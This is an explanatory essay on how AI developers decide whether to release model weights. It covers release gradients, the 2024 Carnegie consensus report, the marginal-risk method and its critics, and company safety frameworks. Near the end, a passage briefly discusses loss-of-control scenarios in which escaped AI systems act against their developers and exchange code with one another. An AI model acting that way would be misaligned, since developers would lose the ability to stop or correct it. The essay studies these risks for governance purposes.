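# Judging AI model releases by the risk they add: release as a spectrum, marginal risk, and the critics

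## The range of ways to release a model, and the Carnegie report of 2024

After training an AI model, a developer has to decide who else may use it and in what form. The developer can keep the model private, sell access to it over the internet, or publish the files for anyone to download. The decision affects who benefits from the model, who can misuse it, and how much control the developer keeps. In 2024 two groups proposed judging such decisions by marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk with a release and the risk in a stated baseline without it, such as a world where people have web search but not the new model. One group, led by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, developed the idea into a method. The other, convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, included the idea among seven points on which its 18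 members could agree.

### Weights, fine-tuning and access through a service

Most arguments about release concern a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The result is a set of files, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model without paying to train it again.

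Someone who holds the weights can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. This shifts the weights and so the behavior. Developers use fine-tuning to adapt a model to tasks such as legal drafting or working in a minority language, and to teach it to refuse harmful requests. Someone with the weights can use the same technique to remove those refusals. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for harmless purposes.

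A developer can offer a model to customers without handing over the weights by running it on its own servers. People use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. Some companies also offer fine-tuning this way. Since every request passes through the developer's machines, the developer can screen requests, limit their number and ban users. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that such measures depend on control over access, so nobody can apply them to every copy once the weights are public.

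"Open" and "closed" are poor labels for this range of releases. "Closed" covers both Google's Flamingo, which outsiders could not use, and OpenAI's GPT-5, which customers could fine-tune. Many models called "open source" come without the training code or data needed to rebuild them. Meta published the weights of its Llama models under a restrictive license but withheld the training code, so "open-weight" is a more exact term for such models.

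### Solaiman's gradient

Irene Solaiman works on policy at Hugging Face, the company that runs the main public repository of open models. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), she replaced the two labels with six levels of access, drawn from systems that developers had publicized between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What people outside the developer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know the model exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
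| Gradual or staged | More over time, as the developer widens access in steps | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Type requests into the developer's site or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Connect their own software, and sometimes fine-tune | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and modify copies, though some components stay private | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Download everything, including training data and code | BigScience's BLOOM |

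Further down the table, outside researchers can audit and study a model more thoroughly, but the developer finds it harder to control what people do with it. Solaiman sees risks at the closed end too. If all models were closed, a few rich companies would decide how the technology behaves, and the same companies would be responsible for finding its faults.

Staged release fits the list a little awkwardly because it is a way of moving between levels. In 2019, OpenAI released four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months, from smallest to largest, and studied possible harms with outside partners between releases. Stability AI planned something similar for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, offering a hosted version first, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Bengio and colleagues leave staging out of their updated list of levels and class it as a precaution instead. They also split some of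 Solaiman's levels, which moves BLOOM out of the top one because its license forbids certain uses, even though anyone can download all of it.

The practice was still in use in June 2026, when OpenAI gave its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners approved by the US government and promised broad access later (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI did so at the Trump administration's request and that the company objected to making the arrangement permanent. Anthropic instead reduced access to its Mythos 5. It unveiled the model, took it offline within days to comply with a government directive, and then restored it for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic could move the model back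 toward the closed end of the spectrum only because it had kept the weights.

### What a developer can release, to whom and when

Solaiman treats the choice of who gets access as separate from the six levels. At a given level, the developer can make access public or "gate" it by choosing who gets in. A company can gate a website, an API or a download, but gating a download is unreliable because the people who receive the files can pass them on. The related idea of structured access comes from the researcher Shevlane. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes it, the developer offers capabilities through a controlled interface so that it can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access.

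Releases also differ in which parts of a model they include. In February 2024 Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 40 people who work on open AI. The resulting paper, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), divides a model into datasets, code and weights, and then divides each of those again. Code, for example, includes the code for training a model and the code for running it, which reveals much less. Weights include the finished version, snapshots from partway through training, and compressed copies. Each piece can have its own documentation, license and safeguards, and a developer can release each one more or less openly. So a company might publish a detailed technical paper and no weights, or the weights and almost nothing about the training data.

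Developers can time the release of each piece separately. A technical developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested publishing papers and the general architecture first, then opening an API or a test page, and releasing the weights last. Developers can also vary who gets access, for example by giving outside auditors full access months before anyone else gets a chat window.

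Publishing a model's weights doesn't necessarily give people access to it, because they may lack the hardware to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on one's own machines took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers, even with the model's numbers stored at reduced precision. Users of the closed GPT-4 needed no special hardware and paid $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $30 per million of output, so a student could more easily use the closed model. But renting computers makes large models easier to run, and small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 could run on a laptop, so cost is weak protection against misuse.

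### The meeting at Bellagio

The Carnegie group started from this more detailed picture. In late April 2024, the Endowment hosted several days of structured discussion at the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center in Italy. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) presented the outcome on July 23, and all the attendees signed it.

The 18 signatories came from organizations that had often disagreed. Deep Ganguli worked at Anthropic, Nicklas Berild Lundblad at Google DeepMind, Polina Zvyagina at Meta and Solaiman at Hugging Face. Aviya Skowron was at EleutherAI, a collective that had released entire models, including the data. Elizabeth Seger, by then at the British think tank Demos, had led a 2023 study that recommended against unrestricted release of the most capable models. Others worked at Harvard, Princeton, Berkeley, Georgetown, the RAND Corporation and Carnegie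 itself. None of the signatories worked for OpenAI or a Chinese developer. The absence of Chinese developers matters more now than it did then, because Chinese companies have since become some of the most important publishers of open weights.

The document has two parts: seven points of "emerging consensus" and seventeen open questions.

Point 1 is that open and closed models both have legitimate roles and will continue to coexist. The signatories write that, for the vast majority of models released up to then, broad public access had caused no known harms that outweighed the apparent benefits. They make an exception for a small subset, mostly future models, whose capabilities could outpace the available safeguards. For these they recommend "precautionary friction", which means slowing the move toward openness without ruling it out. Their two examples are staged release and structured access,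 which they define as access for outside parties designed to serve specific goals. They leave it unclear how many models should face this friction. In point 1 they apply it to "a select subset", but in point 5 they recommend it in many cases for "frontier" models, the most capable of their time, before any release of weights.

The signatories also say in point 1 that the fight between "pro-open" and "anti-open" camps is out of date. That was too hopeful, at least about politics. Two years later, Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* calls the question of open or closed AI "a live policy debate". The Columbia Institute of Global Politics' *Openness as Antidote* recounts that in July 2026 dozens of technology companies signed an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open models prematurely.

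In point 2 the signatories call openness a "multifaceted spectrum" and ask what people want it for. Transparency, competition, safety and wider access are different goals, and publishing weights serves some of them better than others. The signatories compare two hypothetical models. One has open weights and a generous license, but thin documentation and little ability outside English. The other is closed, but comes from a transparently run nonprofit that gives free support to users in poor countries. Which of the two is more open depends on the goal. Publishing weights can also both help and hurt a single goal, because it lets independent researchers find and help fix flaws but also lets bad actors strip out safeguards.

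According to point 3, releasing weights tends to increase both the good and the harm a model can do, but a closed model loses much of its safety advantage if its owner barely monitors its use. Point 7 is a warning against confusing open models with open-source software, which has stricter licensing rules and code that programmers can analyze far more fully than anyone can yet analyze a model's weights.

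In point 4, the signatories write that release decisions should depend on "marginal risks and marginal benefits", and that more capable models should get more rigorous testing before release and monitoring after it. Including benefits matters because a developer that counted only added risk would have a reason to hold back almost anything new. The signatories offer one possible baseline, the risk that already comes from widely available tools such as search engines, but say that others are possible and that choosing a baseline and estimating risk against it still need research. This leaves a large gap, because the same model can add a lot of risk compared with a search engine and very little compared with a rival model released the month before.

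In point 5, the signatories say they had no "compelling evidence" that any major AI company had released an open model "which, in retrospect, it clearly shouldn't have." They call this judgment tentative because nobody yet had a good way to assess a model's overall impact, and testing before release and monitoring after it were both "embryonic at best". With such poor tools, the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. The judgment also leaves out small models, some of which people build specifically to do harm, and which the signatories call a known but neglected problem. It dates from July 2024, so it doesn't cover later releases such as DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model that appeared six months later and matched one of OpenAI's leading closed models on a number of tests.

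Better measurement would not settle every case, because two companies could agree on every test result and still choose differently. The signatories note in point 6 that developers decide on imperfect information, so their choices depend on how much risk and uncertainty they will accept, which is a value judgment. In practice, a small number of for-profit companies, most of them Western, had made nearly all the important decisions, largely in private and with commercial incentives in mind. The signatories do not say who should decide instead, but they ask for consistent, transparent reasoning that takes more than profit into account.

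### The open questions, and what the signatories left out

The seventeen questions cover the benefits and risks of open release, ways of getting better data, risk thresholds, the division of work between companies and governments, and international rules. Several of them raise problems for the seven points. Under question 1, the signatories observe that as open models multiply, each new one may add less risk and less benefit, so it becomes more important to watch the slow drift of the whole field. Under question 3, they worry about "boiling frog" scenarios, in which effects build up too gradually for anyone in charge to respond. A test that looks at one release at a time could miss this buildup. Under question 6, experts disagree about whether better testing can ever settle large policy decisions. Some hope it will show how close a model is to a danger zone, while others expect people to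 keep disputing where that zone is.

The signatories never say how capable a model must be before precautionary friction applies, and Questions 9 and 10 show that they thought an answer was far off. Several companies had begun to publish their own risk thresholds, but in terms so abstract that outsiders could not tell how each company would interpret them. Experts had not agreed whether a threshold should be a number, such as the amount of computing used in training, or a description in words.

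The report states that it "can only speak for its authors" and that its points are not commitments by them or their organizations, so Zvyagina's signature did not oblige Meta to weigh marginal risk before publishing its next model. Carnegie also takes no institutional position on public policy.

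## The case for judging a release by the risk it adds

In 2023 several studies warned that open-weight models could teach people how to build biological weapons. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, objected that these studies had not compared the models with existing sources. The models did give information about dangerous pathogens, but anyone could already find it on Wikipedia or in publications of the US National Academies, so getting it from a model would help them little. They would still have to produce the pathogen in a laboratory and release it, which takes expertise, equipment and practice.

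The policy brief, published by Stanford University that December, applied similar reasoning to other kinds of misuse. Models make disinformation easier to write, but the hard part of an influence campaign is getting people to see the disinformation. A model can write a convincing spear-phishing email, a scam message tailored to its target, but the malware that comes with the email does most of the damage. So a study showing only that a model can answer dangerous questions proves little about whether releasing the model makes anyone less safe. The argument is strongest for models that repeat published facts and weaker for models that can troubleshoot a failed experiment or carry out an attack themselves, because a search engine can do neither.

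### A difference instead of a total

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the objection into a method. (Foundation models are large models that people adapt to many tasks.) They count only the risk from intentional misuse, and their usual baselines are closed models and older technology such as web search. Marginal risk is then a subtraction:

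marginal risk = risk with the release − risk in the baseline

The risk a release adds is often easier to estimate than the total risk. Suppose the yearly harm from one kind of attack is roughly N × p × H, where N is the number of people who try it, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm each success does. If a release raises only the chance of success, from p₀ to p₁, its marginal risk is N × H × (p₁ − p₀). Nobody has reliable figures for N or H for bioterrorism, so nobody can calculate the total with much confidence. But researchers can give two groups the same harmless stand-in for part of the task, and let one group use web search and the other use web search and the model. If both groups do equally well, the model adds close to nothing on that part of the task, whatever N and H are. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found language models did not significantly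 improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone.

The shortcut has limits. If the group with the model does better, N and H matter again, because doubling a tiny risk adds much less risk than doubling a large one. A release might also raise N by making an attack easy enough to attract people who would not otherwise have tried it, and an experiment with recruited volunteers can't detect that.

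The added risk also depends on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow several, including hypothetical ones. For example, a developer could compare publishing a model's weights with offering the same model only through an API. Users can sometimes defeat an API's safeguards with clever prompts or by fine-tuning the model through the service, so an analyst who assumes that closed models are safe will overstate the risk that open ones add.

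### The six steps

The method borrows from threat modeling in computer security, where analysts work out who might attack a system and how. Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to take one kind of misuse at a time and go through six steps:

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, in what way, and with what resources. A lone hacker works differently from a government agency.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this misuse would happen without open models.
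3. Describe the existing defenses, which can be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as laws against distributing child abuse images.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. An open model might only duplicate what people can already get, or produce something that current defenses already stop. Or it might make a new kind of harm possible, or produce so much of an old kind that it overwhelms the police.
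5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk, since they will adapt, sometimes with the help of the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve or how cheap they will become to run.

Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to review seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. In a 2023 study of spear-phishing, Hazell clearly described how low-skilled scammers could leave the writing to a model, but did not examine whether the emails would get past the protections in email services and operating systems. Musser showed that models cut the cost of writing disinformation, but left out the probably larger cost of spreading it, which includes running fake accounts and avoiding moderators. Gopal and colleagues argued that open models could help untrained people obtain pandemic viruses,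 but did not compare the models with information on the internet. The 2023 study led by Elizabeth Seger, later one of the Carnegie signatories, offered no evidence that open models had contributed to malware attacks.

Only a study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material, by Thiel and colleagues, covered all six steps. As a baseline, it found that less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums it examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. It also found that users had made most of the computer-generated material with the open Stable Diffusion models and had disabled the watermarking meant to identify such images.

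Kapoor and colleagues caution that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it isn't enough on its own to show that open models increase the risk to society. Their count of six out of seven doesn't represent the whole field, because they picked only one study for each kind of misuse. They also didn't require the studies to compare open models with anything, so some failed a test they weren't designed to meet.

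### Two worked examples

Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases themselves and reached opposite conclusions. They called both analyses preliminary.

The first case was the use of models to find security flaws in software automatically. Possible attackers ranged from individual hackers to governments. The existing risk was considerable, because an attacker needs only one working flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them. Attackers also had good tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it breaks. Defenders could run the same tools first and fix what they found. They also protected systems in layers, so that one flaw did not expose everything, and paid outsiders to report bugs.

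Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for software flaws with open models. Criminals advertised such tools on the dark web, but it was unclear whether the tools relied on open models. It was also unclear whether keeping models closed would have helped. ChatGPT, which is closed, and the open-weight Llama 2 both spotted the flaw when Kapoor and colleagues showed them vulnerable code. A company monitoring its closed model would also struggle to tell whether someone asking about a flaw wanted to fix it or exploit it. Meanwhile, defenders were using language models to extend fuzzing and to explain what malicious files did. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low.

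That verdict is now dated, since it described the models of early 2024. It assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defense. It also covered only the search for flaws. Kapoor and colleagues say that writing malware needs a separate analysis, and complain that researchers often lump such threats together as "cybersecurity".

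The second case was sexual images of real people, fabricated without their consent. This harm also predated open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women with simpler AI techniques. Defenses were weak because the software ran on ordinary devices and had already spread widely. Social media platforms could remove the images, and the nonprofit Stop NCII coordinated removals across platforms.

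Open models made this much worse. Someone with the weights could fine-tune a model to produce images of a particular person, then share it for people with no technical skill to use. Developers of closed image generators could block such requests, but users of open ones could easily get around the blocks. There were already documented victims. Defense also looked hard, since many image models could run on an iPhone or a MacBook and nobody could withdraw the existing copies. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable. They thought that authorities and platforms could still crack down on models tailored for this purpose and on the images themselves, but expected some of the activity to move to encrypted or anonymous channels.

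The two cases differ most in who benefits from the new tool. A company can use a flaw-finding model to repair its own software, but the target of a fabricated image gets no protection from having an image generator too.

The second case also shows how a general fear of powerful models can lead to the wrong rule. In 2023 some policymakers wanted to license models that took very large amounts of computing power to train. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that the image models behind this documented harm took far less, so the licenses would not have covered them. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?* (2023), a blog post that accompanied the brief, suggested targets closer to the harm, such as CivitAI, a site where users could offer rewards for models that made pornography of real people.

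### The benefits of open weights

Kapoor and colleagues credit open weights with five benefits. The first is that people who hold the weights can set their own rules for how a model behaves, which addresses Solaiman's worry about a few companies deciding this. Open weights also help people build new products. A hospital or bank can adapt a model on its own computers without sending confidential records to an outside company. But developers of open models usually don't see how people use them, so they miss feedback that closed developers use to improve their models.

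Scientists need a model's weights to study how it works internally. They also need the model to stay available so that others can repeat their experiments, but companies regularly retire closed models. Some research requires a model without safety filters, for example to simulate how people behave online, including their abusive language. But to trace how a bias gets from the training data into a model, researchers need the data as well as the weights.

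The fourth benefit is transparency. Open developers make outside audits easier and tend to disclose more. Bommasani and colleagues report that open developers scored 20 percentage points higher on average than closed developers in the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani helped create.

The last benefit is competition. Training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at the computing prices of February 2024, and a company that builds on the published weights avoids that expense. If companies adapt their models in different ways, fewer products will share the same flaws. But Kapoor and colleagues don't expect open weights to reduce the dominance of the few companies that make AI chips, and they acknowledge that the economic benefits are largely undocumented.

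That admission matters because evidence was thin on both sides. The paper's 25 authors included people at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which had all published open models or supported their spread. Many warnings did lack a proper comparison, as the paper argued, but much of its own case for openness also rested on plausible reasoning.

### What the method leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues write that their method is "not a complete framework for making release decisions". Neither the method nor the Carnegie report gives a developer a way to weigh benefits against risks, or to account for what society loses when a useful model stays private. A developer could complete all of the method's six steps, find a moderate added risk of fraud and a large benefit to medical research, and still not know whether to publish.

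The method also works only for risks that somebody has already thought of, because the analyst has to start by naming a threat. And it covers only deliberate misuse. In a footnote, Kapoor and colleagues set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios", in which AI systems seize control from people, so the six steps offer little help to readers who consider such scenarios the main danger. Finally, an analysis can't make organizations cooperate, even if it shows that model developers, for example, need to act together with the social networks where fabricated images spread.

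It is also hard to decide what to do while evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues advise governments to fund research first and to consider further measures if the research shows the marginal risks are significant. The blog post also recommends investing in early warning signs, but urges caution about rules that would reduce the benefits of open models without reducing their harms. In practice, this puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a release. That is reasonable when mistakes are easy to correct, but nobody can recall published weights.

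### From a policy brief to official reports

The idea reached the US government quickly. In October 2023 an executive order called for a report on powerful models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, was assigned the report and asked for public comments. Many groups urged it to focus on marginal risk, including Meta, Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Groups could agree on that focus and still disagree about policy, but some companies had already taken a position. GitHub wrote that the available evidence did not justify government restrictions, and Databricks wanted open weights allowed even for the most capable models.

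NTIA's July 2024 report defined marginal risk more strictly than Kapoor and colleagues had. It counted a risk as marginal only if open weights increased it compared with all three of the following: closed models, other technology and smaller AI models, and the open models already available. Taken literally, this definition would exclude much of the harm from fabricated intimate images, because small models can already produce them. The baseline also changes whenever someone publishes a new open model, because each release is compared with earlier ones.

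NTIA used marginal risk to avoid treating open models more harshly than other systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks, but it said the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one. It admitted that risks meeting all its conditions were hard to assess, because researchers mostly study models that are already out. They might therefore find evidence strong enough to justify a restriction only after the release. The agency recommended monitoring open models without mandating restrictions (NTIA, 2024). According to the news site FedScoop, it planned for the government to collect evidence, evaluate it, and possibly limit access later.

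In October 2024 *Science* published *Considerations for governing open foundation models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), an article by the same ten people who had written the Stanford brief of that title. It concentrated on policy proposals that could hurt open developers even without mentioning them. One example, according to AcaWiki's summary, was making developers liable for what other people do with their models. The article again found limited evidence that openness raised risk overall, with sexual images as the documented exception.

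The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by experts from many countries, described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to evaluate openness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more qualified. It calls marginal risk "one approach" and "complex in practice", since a model's effect on society depends heavily on how people use it after release. It also warns that small increases in risk can add up.

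Good measurements of added risk remain scarce. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones. In November 2026, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) proposed basing precautions on this comparison in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise focused on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models. They want the most intensive testing, outside audits and continued monitoring for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter measures for models well below that level. But they also write that most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. They base this on the January 2025 edition of the international report, not a new count,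 so the judgment was already nearly two years old.

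## The objection that small added risks accumulate

A developer that judges a release by the risk it adds has to choose a baseline to measure from. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes two kinds. A pre-AI baseline is fixed and represents a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so it rises whenever someone releases a more dangerous one. NTIA's definition relied partly on a post-AI baseline, since it included a comparison with existing open models, and OpenAI used a post-AI baseline in 2025 for its open-weight gpt-oss models.

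Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety frameworks, the published policies on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and found them inconsistent about which baseline applied. They warn that a shift toward post-AI baselines could make each model look safe while the total risk society faces from a threat becomes unacceptable.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that every company refuses to release a model that adds more than 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of some disaster, and that each new model adds 0.4 points to the risk left by the one before. If companies compare each model only with the newest existing one, every release is within the limit. But the total increase over a fixed baseline reaches 1.2 points with the third release, which exceeds the limit, and 4 points with the tenth. This example assumes that defenses don't improve. If software companies patched faster as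 models improved, the total would rise more slowly and might even fall.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, calls this problem "risk creep" in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. The Carnegie signatories raised the same worry with their boiling frog analogy. But the Forum also sees drawbacks in a fixed baseline. A company that kept to one could fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI.

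A fixed baseline also treats latecomers oddly. In the example, the rule lets the first two developers release their models but stops the third, even though the third adds as much risk as the first. And if nine models are already out, the total will still be 3.6 even if the tenth developer holds its model back.

A company that includes existing models in its baseline has to decide which ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) prefers marginal risk for threats that predate AI, such as cyberattacks, but finds it unclear whether the baseline should include a company's own earlier models or only its competitors'. Including its own would let a company raise the baseline with each release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with other models can be useful, but calls it a "slippery slope" to make an open-weight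 release depend on a comparison with the developer's previous one.

### What company policies allow

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, examines companies' safety frameworks. As of October 2025, thirteen organizations had published one, and at least six of the frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors' models: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Under this approach, a company could weaken its safeguards after a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible approach in general and object only to using competitors' models as the baseline.

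Anthropic's policy has changed the most. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was much looser. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

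Anthropic replaced this arrangement when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic no longer promises to bring its own risk down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals do. It now separates what it plans to do in any case from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It can still use marginal risk to justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high, but it must then publish a risk report explaining how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to disclose when a model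 poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own share is small, which would at least make a gradual rise in risk easier to see.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the policy's rewrite, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to make promises it won't keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

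OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the most detailed conditions. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly. "To avoid a race to the bottom on safety", it must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to show that they are. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that this framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

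OpenAI's last condition is a real restraint, because if every developer adopted it, no two of them could keep undercutting each other's safeguards. But it still lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards as a less careful company weakens its own, as long as OpenAI's stay slightly stronger.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line from the third version of its framework, announced that September in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The September text still allows weaker protection against theft of a model's weights if the model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. It also describes some safeguards as effective for society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection. *Evaluating AI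 Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored companies' policies, marked Google DeepMind down for allowing risk relative to competitors to justify deployment.

Meta's February 2025 framework includes the comparison in its "critical" threshold, which a model reaches only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies this test. Read literally, the test implies that if two models could each enable the same attack, neither would be critical, because the attacker could always use the other one.

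### Why lowering safeguards can raise the total

A company that wants to relax its safeguards because of a rival has to make three judgments, and Williams and colleagues describe how each can go wrong.

1. The rival's model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold. Companies find this hard to determine even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards while still working out whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on public statements, which can be incomplete or exaggerated.
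2. The rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some of their safeguards secret, and a model's behavior doesn't reveal all of them. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways of testing how well their own safeguards work.
3. Relaxing its own safeguards won't meaningfully raise total risk. The company has to decide what counts as meaningful, which safeguards it can reduce, and by how much.

Competition makes all of this harder, because a company in a hurry has a reason to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rivals'.

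The first two judgments are easier when the rival has published its model's weights, because other companies can test the model themselves. So a powerful open-weight release may give closed developers their best evidence for relaxing their own safeguards. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow such comparisons for security measures but is less clear about safety measures.

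The third judgment remains difficult. Suppose a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon, and one available model would provide it. A second company might argue that its own safeguards no longer matter. For misuse risk to stay the same after it lowers them, three conditions would have to hold:

- Awareness: the terrorist knows about the first model. Information about its dangerous abilities may not be public, and the terrorist may simply use a better-known one.
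- Low switching costs: the terrorist can move to the first model easily. This is often true, but moving from a chat service to an open-weight model can take hardware and technical skill.
- No gain from combining models: the second model adds nothing to what the first can do. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, because models have different strengths and an attacker can use one for each part of a task.

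The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice or worsens a user's delusions, the harm depends on how many people use it, and an equally unsafe chatbot from another company doesn't protect them. When a second company lowers its safeguards, its own users face the danger too.

Small added risks can also accumulate for loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer can't stop it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event. A second model with the same chance could nearly double the risk, to 1.99% if the two chances are independent. Several escaped models might also exchange code or make each other's behavior worse. The six steps from Kapoor and colleagues deal only with deliberate misuse, so a company can't cite them to support applying marginal risk to accidents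 or loss of control.

### Whether other people's recklessness is an excuse

Even if a company got all three judgments right, it would still face the moral objection that other people's recklessness doesn't normally excuse one's own. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

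They also describe a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can correctly say that the worker would have become ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, because "it would have happened without me" can be true of each person who contributed to a harm, and accepting it as a defense would leave nobody responsible.

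European transport regulation also uses a relative standard. Under a principle known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, meaning "globally at least as good", a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The AI companies' clauses instead let the least careful competitor set the standard. Biosecurity is a closer parallel. Researchers there sometimes reason that one more laboratory working with a virus adds little risk if several already do, although, as Williams and colleagues note, they work under strict oversight that AI companies don't have.

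Critics of marginal risk also make a more practical objection, that developers can get around a limit on the risk each release adds by releasing in smaller steps. Under a 1-point limit, a developer whose next model would add 2 points of risk could instead release five versions that add 0.4 points each, for the same total. A limit on the risk added per year would stop one company from doing this. But if ten companies each added the 1 point a year they were allowed, the total would still rise by 10 points a year.

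The reply is that one company's restraint may buy very little safety. Another invented example makes the case with extreme numbers. Several developers are trying to build a system powerful enough to kill everyone. Each has an independent 80% chance of succeeding. Whoever succeeds first decides the outcome for the whole world, and has only a 10% chance of having made the system safe. The risk of catastrophe is then the chance that at least one developer succeeds, multiplied by 90%:

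| Developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Risk of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

A company deciding whether to become the third developer would lower the risk only from 89.28% to 86.4% by staying out. If taking part would let it do useful safety research, it might reasonably conclude that joining was better.

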